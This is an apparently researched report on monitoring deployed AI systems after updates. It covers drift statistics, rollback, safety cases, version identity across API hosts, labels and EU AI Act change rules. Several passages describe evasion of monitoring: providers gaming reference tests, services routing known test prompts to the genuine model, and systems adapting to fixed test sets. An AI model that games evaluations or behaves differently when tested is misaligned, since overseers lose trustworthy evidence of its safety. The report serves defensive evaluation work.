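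There is little agreement on how to monitor AI systems after release. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on this, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that people across the field want such monitoring, but that validated methods and even common terms are only beginning to appear. How often to monitor is an open question.

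### Recording the configuration

The record should be detailed enough for somebody to rebuild the tested system. The shop should record the exact model version, the instructions, the tools and their permissions, the filters, the memory setting, the computing budget and the randomness setting. It should also keep the test requests, the replies, and the name and version of the judge.

The model behind a product name can change, so the name doesn't identify which version was tested. Abraham and Bucknall describe a better method used by Replicate, a company that hosts AI models. It identifies each version by a content hash, a code calculated from the model's files. A tester who records the hash can later check that the service is still running an identical copy. The shop can hash its own instructions and tool settings the same way, even if its AI company offers nothing similar for the model.

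### A fixed set and a fresh set

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on two sets of requests. One set, which software engineers call a regression set, is fixed from one version to the next. If the judge also stays the same, a clear change in the results points to a change in the system. But a fixed set gradually stops resembling what customers ask, and it can't reveal problems with kinds of request it doesn't contain.

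The fresh set comes from current use, so it includes the pesticide questions that nobody asked last year. However, a higher failure rate could come from the new version or from harder requests. The shop can tell which by sending the fresh requests to the old version too. If both versions fail equally often, the requests have become harder, but if only the new version fails more often, the update is probably the cause.

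### How many tests does it take to notice a change?

Suppose the old version gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of requests, and the shop wants to know whether an update has doubled the rate to 0.2%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of separate requests to send to each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the shop an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The shop would need about 23,500 tests per version, or 47,000 in total.

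| Old rate | New rate | Tests per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,100 |

A harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to monitor in this way. Large changes are much easier to find than small ones, as the last row shows. The shop's assistant handles 200 conversations a day, so collecting 23,500 would take almost four months. If the AI company updates the model every month, the shop will never be able to tell from live conversations alone whether the rate has doubled.

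Sending the same requests to both versions can reduce the number of requests needed. If the update adds new failures and fixes none of the old ones, about 7,850 requests are enough. The reduction is smaller when replies vary at random, because the two versions then often fail on different requests by chance.

The problem is worse for a set-up with only one user. A customer whose stored notes make her assistant unlike anybody else's might send it ten requests a day. At that rate, 23,500 requests would take more than six years, and her notes would change many times in that period. The shop could combine her results with those of similar customers, but only by assuming that the assistant behaves the same way for all of them. It could also run test requests on a copy of her set-up, but this would mean using her private notes, and 300 tests without a failure would show only that the failure rate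 is below about 1%.

### Watching for small changes that add up

Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop tests every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a balance between false alarms and slow detection, a problem statisticians have studied since the 1950s.

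One of the classic methods keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − p₀ − d).

Here xₜ is 1 if reply number t is harmful and 0 if it is safe, p₀ is the accepted failure rate, and d is a small allowance for chance. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold. With p₀ at 0.1% and d at 0.05%, each safe reply lowers the total by 0.0015, though never below zero, and each harmful one raises it by almost 1. The total falls back towards zero after an occasional failure, but climbs if failures come too often.

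With a threshold of 5, a rise to 0.2% would set off the alarm after roughly 10,000 replies, or 50 days at the shop. A rise to 1% would set it off after about 600 replies, or three days. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but detect a rise more slowly. A person or an automatic judge also has to label every reply.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tried a monitor of this kind on questions to two companies' customer service accounts. The system reuses a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, and the monitor tracked how often reuse would be correct in borderline cases. During an earlier period, that rate was 1.01% for Comcast's account and 1.47% for Amazon's. Comcast's rate later shifted, and the monitor flagged the change at case 664 of 1,106. It gave no false alarm for Amazon, whose rate stayed stable. These results are encouraging for rates near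 1%, but they cover only two accounts, and the researchers already knew something had gone wrong with Comcast's.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test based on betting. The tester sends the same prompts to the old and new versions and scores each reply from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier batches, starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on how the two versions' scores will differ in the next batch. The stake grows when the network bets correctly. If the two versions behave alike, no betting strategy can expect to make a profit, and the stake is unlikely ever to reach 20. The tester can therefore check after every batch and report a change if the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm across all the checks.

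To evaluate the test, the researchers fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. False alarms stayed below 5%.

These changes took far fewer prompts to detect than the 23,500 in the shop's example, but they were also much easier to find. The fine-tuning was meant to undo the models' safety training, and every reply received a toxicity score, whereas the shop is counting rare failures. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase. The test also requires a way to score the behaviour, and researchers still lack one for deception.

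A safeguard for the old model can also become outdated. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), researchers replaced the model in a system that looks up documents to answer questions. The system's miss rate averaged 9.9%, just within the 10% target, when they calibrated it on fresh data from the new model, but rose to as much as 16.4% when they kept the old model's scores. If the shop's filter blocks replies above a certain risk score, the shop should recheck that cutoff after each model update.

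### Deciding whether a change matters

An alarm means behaviour has changed, but the change may be harmless. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous monitoring, gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about mixing medicines. The monitor's baseline, taken from an accepted earlier period, is that 96% of replies are cautious, for instance citing a source or suggesting a clinician, and 4% are confident and cite nothing. A confident reply is therefore unusual, but it may be correct. If the assistant answered 200 such questions a day, about eight replies would be confident even if nothing had changed, so the monitor should raise an alarm for a run of them rather than for each one, and somebody should then read those replies.

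Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger to replace vague legal terms such as "material change".

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Replies to a large set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documents |
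| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Abraham and Bucknall describe any numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours should count. A provider could also game the triggers by making sure its system does well on the reference tests while the system's behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders run secret ones, would make this harder but not impossible. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist because the triggers would add costs and expose them to more audits. They point out that aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules for changes.

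The proposal has a gap because its capability and drift triggers depend on test results, so somebody must already have decided to run the tests. A component change is the only trigger that a provider knows about immediately, but by itself it leads only to disclosure. When xAI's update switched on Grok's outdated instructions, the component trigger alone would have required only a log entry. A better rule would require a short run of the fixed set after every component change, to show whether either of the other triggers applies.

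### Drift limits

A drift limit is the amount of change a company accepts without further review. In Richter and colleagues' test, the limit is a tolerance that lowers the winnings from each bet, so only larger differences make the stake grow. To choose a limit, they first measured a harmless change. Llama 3 with different randomness settings was 0.0038 away from the original on their scale, while a version tuned to refuse less was 0.076 away.

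In every run with the limit at 0.0038, the test flagged all five models that the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks. With higher limits, it stopped flagging the models that had changed less. The model that changed most had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It became more toxic than the version tuned to refuse less, so a company shouldn't raise the limit just because an update looks harmless.

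The shop can set its own limit in the same way, by running the approved version twice and measuring how much the results differ by chance. As with retraining on feedback, it should compare each update with the last version it assessed in full, as well as with the previous update.

### Going back to an earlier version

When a change goes over the limit, the shop can restore an earlier version of the assistant or restrict it, for example by switching off its email access. Vadlamani and colleagues note that repairs after release have to be quick, which rules out retraining the whole model.

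Restoring an earlier version is simpler if the company keeps separate versions of the memory and the weights. Abbas and colleagues suggest putting new information into memory first, where staff can correct or delete it. They suggest updating the weights less often, and only with regression tests. Qiu recommends keeping separate records for memory rollbacks and weight rollbacks. After an incident, the records should also show which memory entry, document, tool result or update came before the harm.

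Suppose an update makes the shop's assistant promise refunds too readily, and staff restore the old model after two weeks. The customer notes from those weeks may still contain the promises, and the old model will now read them. Deleting all the recent notes would remove the promises, but it would also remove useful details such as a customer's new address or a warning about her dog. Nobody has tested the old model with the new notes, so the restored system needs at least a short test.

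Sometimes the old version is no longer available. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. Before it accepts an update, the shop should check how long it will be able to return to the old version. Returning won't undo every result of a bad update, such as emails and refunds that have already gone out.

### A living safety case

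A safety case sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, whose designs change slowly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of safety case for AI systems that keep changing. Each claim applies to a stated version of the system and has an indicator with limits set in advance. After an update, the company has to show that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version did no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the indicators are still within their limits. It also keeps a dated record of who approved the release.

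The table shows what this might look like for the shop, with invented thresholds.

| Claim | Version it covers | Indicator | The claim reopens at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.5% of replies are harmful | Current model, instructions and tools | Harmful replies in 3,000 tests | 9 |
| Staff approve every refund | Current payment tool | Refunds with no approval on record | 1 |
| Customers who mention poisoning get emergency advice | Current model and instructions | Replies without the advice, in 100 tests | 1 |
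| Stored notes don't make replies more harmful | Current model and memory system | Extra harmful replies when 1,000 tests include invented customer histories | 5 |

The shop's 3,000 clean tests before launch would have supported a stricter initial limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. But that limit would be impractical to maintain, because a system with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. With a limit of 0.5%, the shop can accept up to eight failures in 3,000 tests, which give an upper bound of about 0.48%.

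Suppose that on a Monday the manager adds an instruction to keep every customer happy. The claims about harmful replies and poisoning cover only the old instructions, so the staff rerun the tests for both. All the poisoning messages get the right advice, but 11 of the 3,000 general requests get harmful replies. The estimated rate of harmful replies is 0.37%, still below the limit, but its upper bound is 0.61%, which is above the limit. The claim about harmful replies may be true, but the evidence no longer supports it, so the staff reopen it.

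On Wednesday the staff restore the old instructions and read the 11 replies, most of which promise refunds against shop policy. They don't reopen the claim about staff approval, because no refund went out without it. They delete false promises from the notes that the assistant saved over the two days, then reword the instruction and test again. They include some new requests to avoid fitting the wording only to the old ones. The new test has three failures, and the upper bound is 0.26%. The poisoning tests again show no failures, so the manager approves the new wording and records the date and version.

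Lee and colleagues require "no statistically significant degradation" between versions, which is a weak standard because even a large decline may not be statistically significant in a small test. With 300 tests per version, the shop would usually miss a rise from 0.1% to 1%, so a company could meet the standard by testing less. An upper bound, as in the shop's first claim, is harder to meet with fewer tests. Lee and colleagues also haven't tried their method for updates on a real system. Their case study, of an AI tool that scores bids for government contracts, uses a different part of their approach.

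### Audits in real use

The indicators cover only problems that somebody expected. Audits of the live system can find others, depending partly on who does the audit. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a company's own staff can inspect its training data and internal systems, while outside researchers and users usually see only inputs and outputs. But users run into failures that nobody planned to test for.

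Auditors also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. The developer replied that it was fair because a given risk score meant the same thing for each group. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides defined fairness differently, and there is even less agreement on how to define safety.

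Personalised systems make it even harder to keep an assessment current. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that most audits test a system with no memory, treat everyone in a demographic group alike, and assume that what harms a person never changes. In one of Cha's examples, someone at first enjoys food suggestions from their own culture but later sees them as a stereotype. If the suggestions have stayed the same, a test that compares replies would find no change.

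Cha therefore wants users and their communities to help define harm, and to keep doing so after release. WeAudit, an existing tool, lets people examine an AI system together and report problems to its developers. But this takes work, and the people who do it may not be the ones who benefit. If the system instead learned what each person finds harmful, users would have to reveal more about themselves. Cha expects both burdens to fall hardest on minority groups.

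Cha argues convincingly that tests without memory miss some harms, but doesn't measure how many more a user audit would find. User reports also can't give a failure rate, because most people never report anything and some don't notice the harm. The shop could add a "report this reply" button, and once a year pay a few long-standing customers to sit down with a member of staff and go through their own conversations. Any new problem they find can become a request in the fixed set.

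### Privacy, cost and late alarms

Monitoring intrudes on customers' privacy. A person or a program has to read tens of thousands of live conversations to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, and some of those conversations are about illness or debt. An automatic judge that stores only its verdicts would expose less, but somebody still has to read a sample to check the judge. The shop could do most of its monitoring on conversations with invented customers and use real conversations only for questions that the invented ones can't answer. It should tell customers which of their conversations it reads and how long it keeps them.

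To control cost, Richter and colleagues suggest screening for changes with a few hundred prompts and running the full evaluation only when the screening finds one. This works for large changes in common behaviour. For rare harms, a small screening test will usually find nothing whether or not the system has become worse, so the money is better spent on preventing them.

A monitor that counts failures also can't prevent the first ones. With the running total above, at least six customers must receive harmful replies before the alarm goes off. Releasing an update to 5% of customers first doesn't reduce that number, because the alarm depends on replies rather than elapsed time, but it does limit further harm if the judge takes a day to label the replies. The shop may be able to tolerate six bad refund promises, but not six wrong answers about a poisoned child. For harms that serious, it needs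 safeguards that work before the reply goes out, such as a filter that recognises poisoning and shows the emergency number.

If a system learns from being tested, the shop can test a frozen copy with memory and training switched off. That copy shows only how the system behaves now, so the shop also has to let another copy learn from simulated customers and test how its behavior changes. The shop should also keep part of its fixed set of test requests secret and replace some of it regularly. If the failure rate falls on the old requests but not on new ones of similar difficulty, the system or the people improving it may have adapted to the test.

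## Can users and outsiders tell what was tested and whether it applies to them?

The garden shop's staff can look up which version of the assistant they tested, but their customers can't. The shop also can't look up which version was tested by the AI company that supplies its model. When the company publishes a safety report, the shop needs to know whether the report covers the model it is paying for. A customer needs to know whether anyone tested the assistant for people like her.

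### From a safety report to a running model

To apply a safety report to a live service, an outsider needs the report to name the exact snapshot the testers used and the service to identify the snapshot behind each reply. The outsider also needs a way to confirm the match, because a service can return the right name while running something else. Abraham and Bucknall call this link between report and service a chain of custody, after the records of who has handled a piece of evidence.

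If the chain breaks, the report may still be accurate, but nobody outside the company can tell which system it describes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls such a claim "unbound". In one of its examples, reports emerged in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in several jurisdictions took action, but it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had released to fix the problem.

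### Nine companies and no complete chain

Abraham and Bucknall looked for this chain at nine companies that offer their own models to programmers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change records and safety reports. Four more questions apply to seven services that host other companies' models, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI. The nine companies earned 44% of the available points on average. Scores ranged from 8 out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

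| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compare safety between versions | 6 |
| Document a name that stays fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| List which snapshot each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Name the tested snapshot in the safety report | 1 (partly) |
| Let an outsider match a reply to a safety report | 0 |
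| Tie the usage policy to particular versions | 0 |

Most of these companies publish safety results, but outsiders can't tell which version of the service was tested. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers can request a dated snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores.

Anthropic came closest to letting outsiders tell what was tested. It says in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the report.

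People who use a chatbot have even less information than programmers. Seven of the nine companies run one, and none of the seven disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used. Eight of the nine keep a public record of changes, but only two flag changes that affect safety.

Outsiders could run their own tests, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that may restrict this. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, and the other five companies' terms forbid certain competitive uses in language that could cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

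The scorecard has limits. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies separately. The evidence comes from public documents and ordinary access to the services, so a zero means only that a practice isn't publicly visible, and the company may still follow it internally. A few statements in the paper don't match its results. In the text, four companies document changes in the behaviour of existing models, but the score beside it is three. The paper also calls Cohere the highest-scoring company, which is true only of the percentages (62.9% against OpenAI's 62.2%, because two questions did not apply to Cohere).

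These errors don't affect the main finding. Wherever all nine companies scored zero, the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples and found none.

### One name, many systems

DeepSeek used the same name, "deepseek-chat", for ten documented releases in nineteen months, or about one every two months. A test result recorded only under that name would usually have been out of date within a few months.

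The same model can also differ between hosts. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not apply. Together AI states the low precision at which it stores the weights of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses. Cohere withdrew one of its models from its own service in September 2025, but Amazon planned to keep it available for another eleven months.

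A host may also replace the model. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, reports that Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. The company announced this publicly, but a customer who missed the announcement would have kept requesting the old model by name without knowing that a different one was responding.

Replicate's content hashes, described in the previous section, show that a service can tell customers more about what it runs. Together AI discloses the precision of its models, which suggests that other hosts could provide such details if they chose to. But a hash identifies only the files it covers, and customers still have to trust the host to run those files.

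Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* makes a similar written promise that the company won't update the weights behind an existing model name and will release any new version under a new name. But the company may change the surrounding software, including the safety classifiers and the router, and this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. If the garden shop relies on one of those classifiers to block harmful replies, the fixed name doesn't guarantee the same protection as before.

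OpenAI offered a more detailed identifier, a "system fingerprint" sent with each reply that was supposed to indicate the set-up behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings. The four dated snapshots they tested, which should have been the most stable, each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the replies under any model name, so two random replies under the same name would have matching fingerprints less than a fifth of the time.

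Many of these differences may have harmless causes, such as a request going to different hardware. OpenAI doesn't publicly document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not measure whether safety changed with it. But a fingerprint that changes on most requests can't help a customer notice an important change. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint as outdated and left it out of its newer programming interface.

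### When the same version behaves differently

In *The name is not the model*, a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both directly and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. A system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven AI judges scored the replies, and by their median rating, 57% of the replies from OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% of those from Google.

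Nearly all of the difference came from moderately serious requests, such as those about fraud or hacking. On the 14 most dangerous requests, OpenRouter's version complied twice and Google's once, so a safety test limited to extreme cases would have missed the gap.

The researcher then used OpenRouter to query Gemini through two routes that both reported the same dated version. The model complied far more often through one route than through the other. On OpenRouter's usual route, compliance with the same requests fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days while the reported version stayed the same.

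This is strong evidence that a system's safety can't always be inferred from its version name, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The experiment covers only one model name and one intermediary. Between the first two runs, 36 of the 100 decisions changed, although the overall rate stayed at 57%. Switching off Google's adjustable safety filters made almost no difference, so they probably don't explain the gap. The researcher could not tell whether the routes had different weights, hidden instructions or other settings.

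*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reaches a similar conclusion from a separate audit of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None met all the conditions for a chain of custody in its public documents. The conditions included a named test version, a matching identifier from the service, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows an old safety claim. The audit and the scorecard both rely on public documents, so they would miss information that companies give only to regulators or large customers.

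The ICML audit also includes four small experiments. One looked at replies that steer a person towards safety without refusing, which a test that counts only refusals could misjudge. Another compared services running DeepSeek V3, and a third compared languages within one service. The last repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied with the type of reply, the service, the language and the date.

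The audit could not trace these differences to a cause. Suppose the shop sends the same request every morning and the reply changes on day 12. The company may have updated the weights, edited a hidden instruction, tightened a filter or switched to different hardware. Or it may not have deliberately changed anything. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that replies can vary even at the least random setting, because of factors such as caching and how many requests a server handles at once. Finding the cause would require changing one component while keeping the others fixed, which only the company can do.

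### Checking the match from outside

A company could use cryptographic attestation to prove which system it is running. Secure hardware would sign each reply with a key tied to a record of the exact weights and settings, so changing either would change the record. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this the stronger method, but the company has to take part and set it up honestly, and the infrastructure for commercial-scale use doesn't yet exist.

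Outsiders can instead compare a service's replies with those of a trusted copy. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, send a prompt with a limited set of likely answers many times and count how often each answer comes back. If the trusted copy gives answer i with probability pᵢ and the service gives it with probability qᵢ, the difference between them is

D = Σ qᵢ · ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ).

D is zero if the two behave identically. If the trusted copy answers "yes" 70% of the time and the service 50% of the time, D is about 0.09. The researchers correct for chance and average the result over many prompts. Because an average can hide occasional bad runs, they also have the service write long texts and record how far each departs from what the trusted copy would likely write.

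Occasional bad runs matter most for agents. Suppose one server in twenty runs a damaged copy of the model, and each step of a task goes to a random server. A single question reaches the damaged copy 5% of the time, but a 20-step task reaches it at least once 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Results from seven services running DeepSeek models fit this pattern, though with so few services they are only suggestive. Neither measure had much relation to scores on a set of difficult science questions, but where the worst runs were especially bad, success on computer tasks fell as the tasks involved more of the model's output.

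Such tests can show that a service differs from the trusted copy, but they can't identify which component is responsible. They may also miss subtle changes. In one comparison from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier could almost perfectly distinguish a large Llama model from copies stored at lower precision, but it did about as well as guessing with a smaller Llama model.

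A dishonest service could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest using a secret, regularly changed set of prompts alongside the public set, which lets others repeat the check.

Researchers who test a hosted model could keep similar records for their readers. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that the conference require any paper whose main claims depend on a hosted model to include a small set of repeatable checks, such as whether the model still refuses certain requests.

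### A matching snapshot is only part of the system

Even if the shop could prove it was using the tested snapshot, the company's report would not cover the shop's instructions, its customers' stored notes or its email tool. Each of these can change how often the same model gives harmful replies, as described in earlier sections.

Published results also depend on how the company set up its tests. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its main tests of difficult requests without the protections it adds around the model, but kept those protections on in the tests for users under 18. OpenAI also warns that its error rates don't represent ordinary use, because it chose hard cases. A reader who missed these conditions could easily overestimate how dangerous ChatGPT is, or compare two scores that measure different things.

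The published numbers can change too. OpenAI's dated list of changes to the report shows that it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark nineteen days after publication because of a faulty test set-up. It also revised figures in its launch announcement, including a rate of made-up answers first given as 4.2%. A spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, scaffold and test run (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026).

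Some systems notify users when they switch models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could pass requests about subjects such as cybersecurity to an older, less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8. One product name therefore covered two models, but users saw a message when the less powerful one was answering.

### Safety labels for different users

Judd and McGregor propose labels that work like those on food or medicine, but with different contents for different kinds of user. Assessors first identify the hazards of a particular use, including harms that have already happened, and then build tests to estimate how likely or severe each harm is. Experts combine the results into a full set of statistics, which the assessors condense into short labels.

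The paper starts with specific hazards because words such as "safe" and "fair" mean different things to different people. Even expert raters often disagree about whether a conversation with a chatbot is safe. To test software that ranks job applicants, assessors would therefore submit identical CVs under names associated with different ethnic groups and measure the difference in scores, rather than give the software a general rating for fairness.

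Judd and McGregor's example of diet advice shows why one label isn't enough. Suppose 0.2% of an assistant's replies about diet are harmful to most users, but 6% are harmful to people with an eating disorder, who make up 2% of users. A single label giving the average, about 0.3%, would understate the risk to that group by a factor of 19.

Assessors could produce both figures from the same replies by scoring them twice, once for each kind of user. But if the assistant remembers that a user has an eating disorder, its replies may change, so the assessors would need new tests that include that memory.

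OpenAI's separate results for users under 18 are a step in this direction, and they include a category for eating disorders. But an adult with an eating disorder can't tell from these results how the assistant would respond to her.

A personal label also raises a privacy problem, since a company can't select the right one unless it knows about the user's condition. The shop could avoid this by publishing every row and letting customers find their own. With invented results, its label might look like this:

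| If you... | What the shop tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ask about orders or returns | 3,000 requests, without stored notes | 3 harmful replies |
| report that somebody has swallowed a product | 100 messages | All got emergency advice |
| have let the assistant store notes about you | 1,000 requests, with and without invented histories | 2 more harmful replies with the histories |
| write in Spanish | Nothing | Unknown |

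The label would also need a date and the version of the assistant. When a change makes the staff reopen a safety claim, they should mark the row for that claim as unknown until they retest it. The last row is as important as the others because, without it, customers might assume that the English results apply to them.

### Do labels inform people or reassure them?

Judd and McGregor planned to compare labels in user studies. They wanted labels that help people decide whether to use a system, lead them to correct conclusions about its hazards, and leave them feeling able to make an informed choice. The last aim could conflict with the other two, because a green tick might make people feel well informed even if they wrongly believed the system had been tested for their situation.

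Judd and McGregor warn that a single seal could encourage blind trust, and they note that consumers have difficulty with broad terms such as "fairness". They cite a 2023 study of AI certification labels by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues for both points. That study concerned certification in general, so it doesn't settle whether labels that vary with the user would work better. A personal label could be more accurate and still inspire too much confidence, because it appears to have been made for the reader.

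Judd and McGregor's team began four assessments in November 2023, covering information lookup, code suggestions, job applications and how language models represent different identity groups. The team doesn't appear to have published its planned label studies, so its own answer to this section's question is still missing. UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety*, the web page of the institute where Judd and McGregor worked, now highlights "Agile AI assessments", methods for evaluating AI systems quickly.

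The garden shop could run its own small study before relying on a label. It could show one random group of customers the table, another a simple "safety tested" badge, and a third nothing. It could then ask all three groups whether the shop had tested the assistant in Spanish, and whether they would follow its advice about a swallowed pesticide without calling a doctor. If the badge made more people say yes to both, the shop shouldn't use it, even if customers liked it.

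## What do laws and company policies require when a system changes?

If the garden shop rewrites its assistant's instructions or connects the assistant to email, probably no AI safety law will require the shop to test it again. Rules about changes to AI systems mostly cover high-stakes uses, such as hiring and medicine, and the developers of the most powerful models. The rules differ on which changes require a new assessment and who must do it.

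### The EU's definition of a substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides whether somebody can get a loan. Before such a system is sold, its provider, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

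Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, covers only changes that come after the system is on sale or in use and that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels regulation think tank, explains that the change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

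Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers do the new assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, including hiring, education and credit. This assessment can also be smaller than the first. CERRE points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests of anything the change doesn't affect.

These duties do not apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish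 Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A system already on the market by its deadline is generally exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, so an update can bring an old system under those rules for the first time.

### Changes planned in advance

The Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes this kind of learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. It gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment, but these examples offer little guidance on a chatbot's memory.

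The exception for planned changes gives providers a reason to define the first assessment broadly, because more later changes will then qualify. But "the system will improve with use" should not be enough as a plan. According to CERRE, changes from learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

A planned change to one system can also make another less reliable. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second company's system monitors patients afterwards and uses the risk score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first company releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The scores no longer mean what they did when the alarm system was tested, so the alarm system may get worse even though it hasn't changed. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification,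 and the Act doesn't make clear who should test the combination.

Compliance is harder for agents that change in unplanned ways. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the EU AI Act if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace. This is a legal analysis, not a court ruling, but the reasoning is sound, because a provider that can't tell how its agent has changed can't show that the change was planned.

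### Would the shop's changes count?

The shop's customer assistant isn't high-risk, so suppose the shop also buys an AI system that ranks applicants for sales jobs. The vendor has assessed the system for that purpose. The table applies CERRE's analysis to the four kinds of change from the start of this report, assuming the vendor planned none of them.

| Change to the hiring system | Substantial modification? | Why |
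|---|---|---|
| New instructions that favour applicants with retail experience | Unclear | The ranking changes, but perhaps not enough to affect accuracy or bias requirements |
| A new tool that analyses applicants' videos | Probably | It adds a new function, new data and new risks |
| Memory of earlier applicants and hiring decisions | Unclear | It adds a source of data that could affect later scores |
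| Fine-tuning on staff performance reviews | Probably | The vendor did not test the system on this kind of data |

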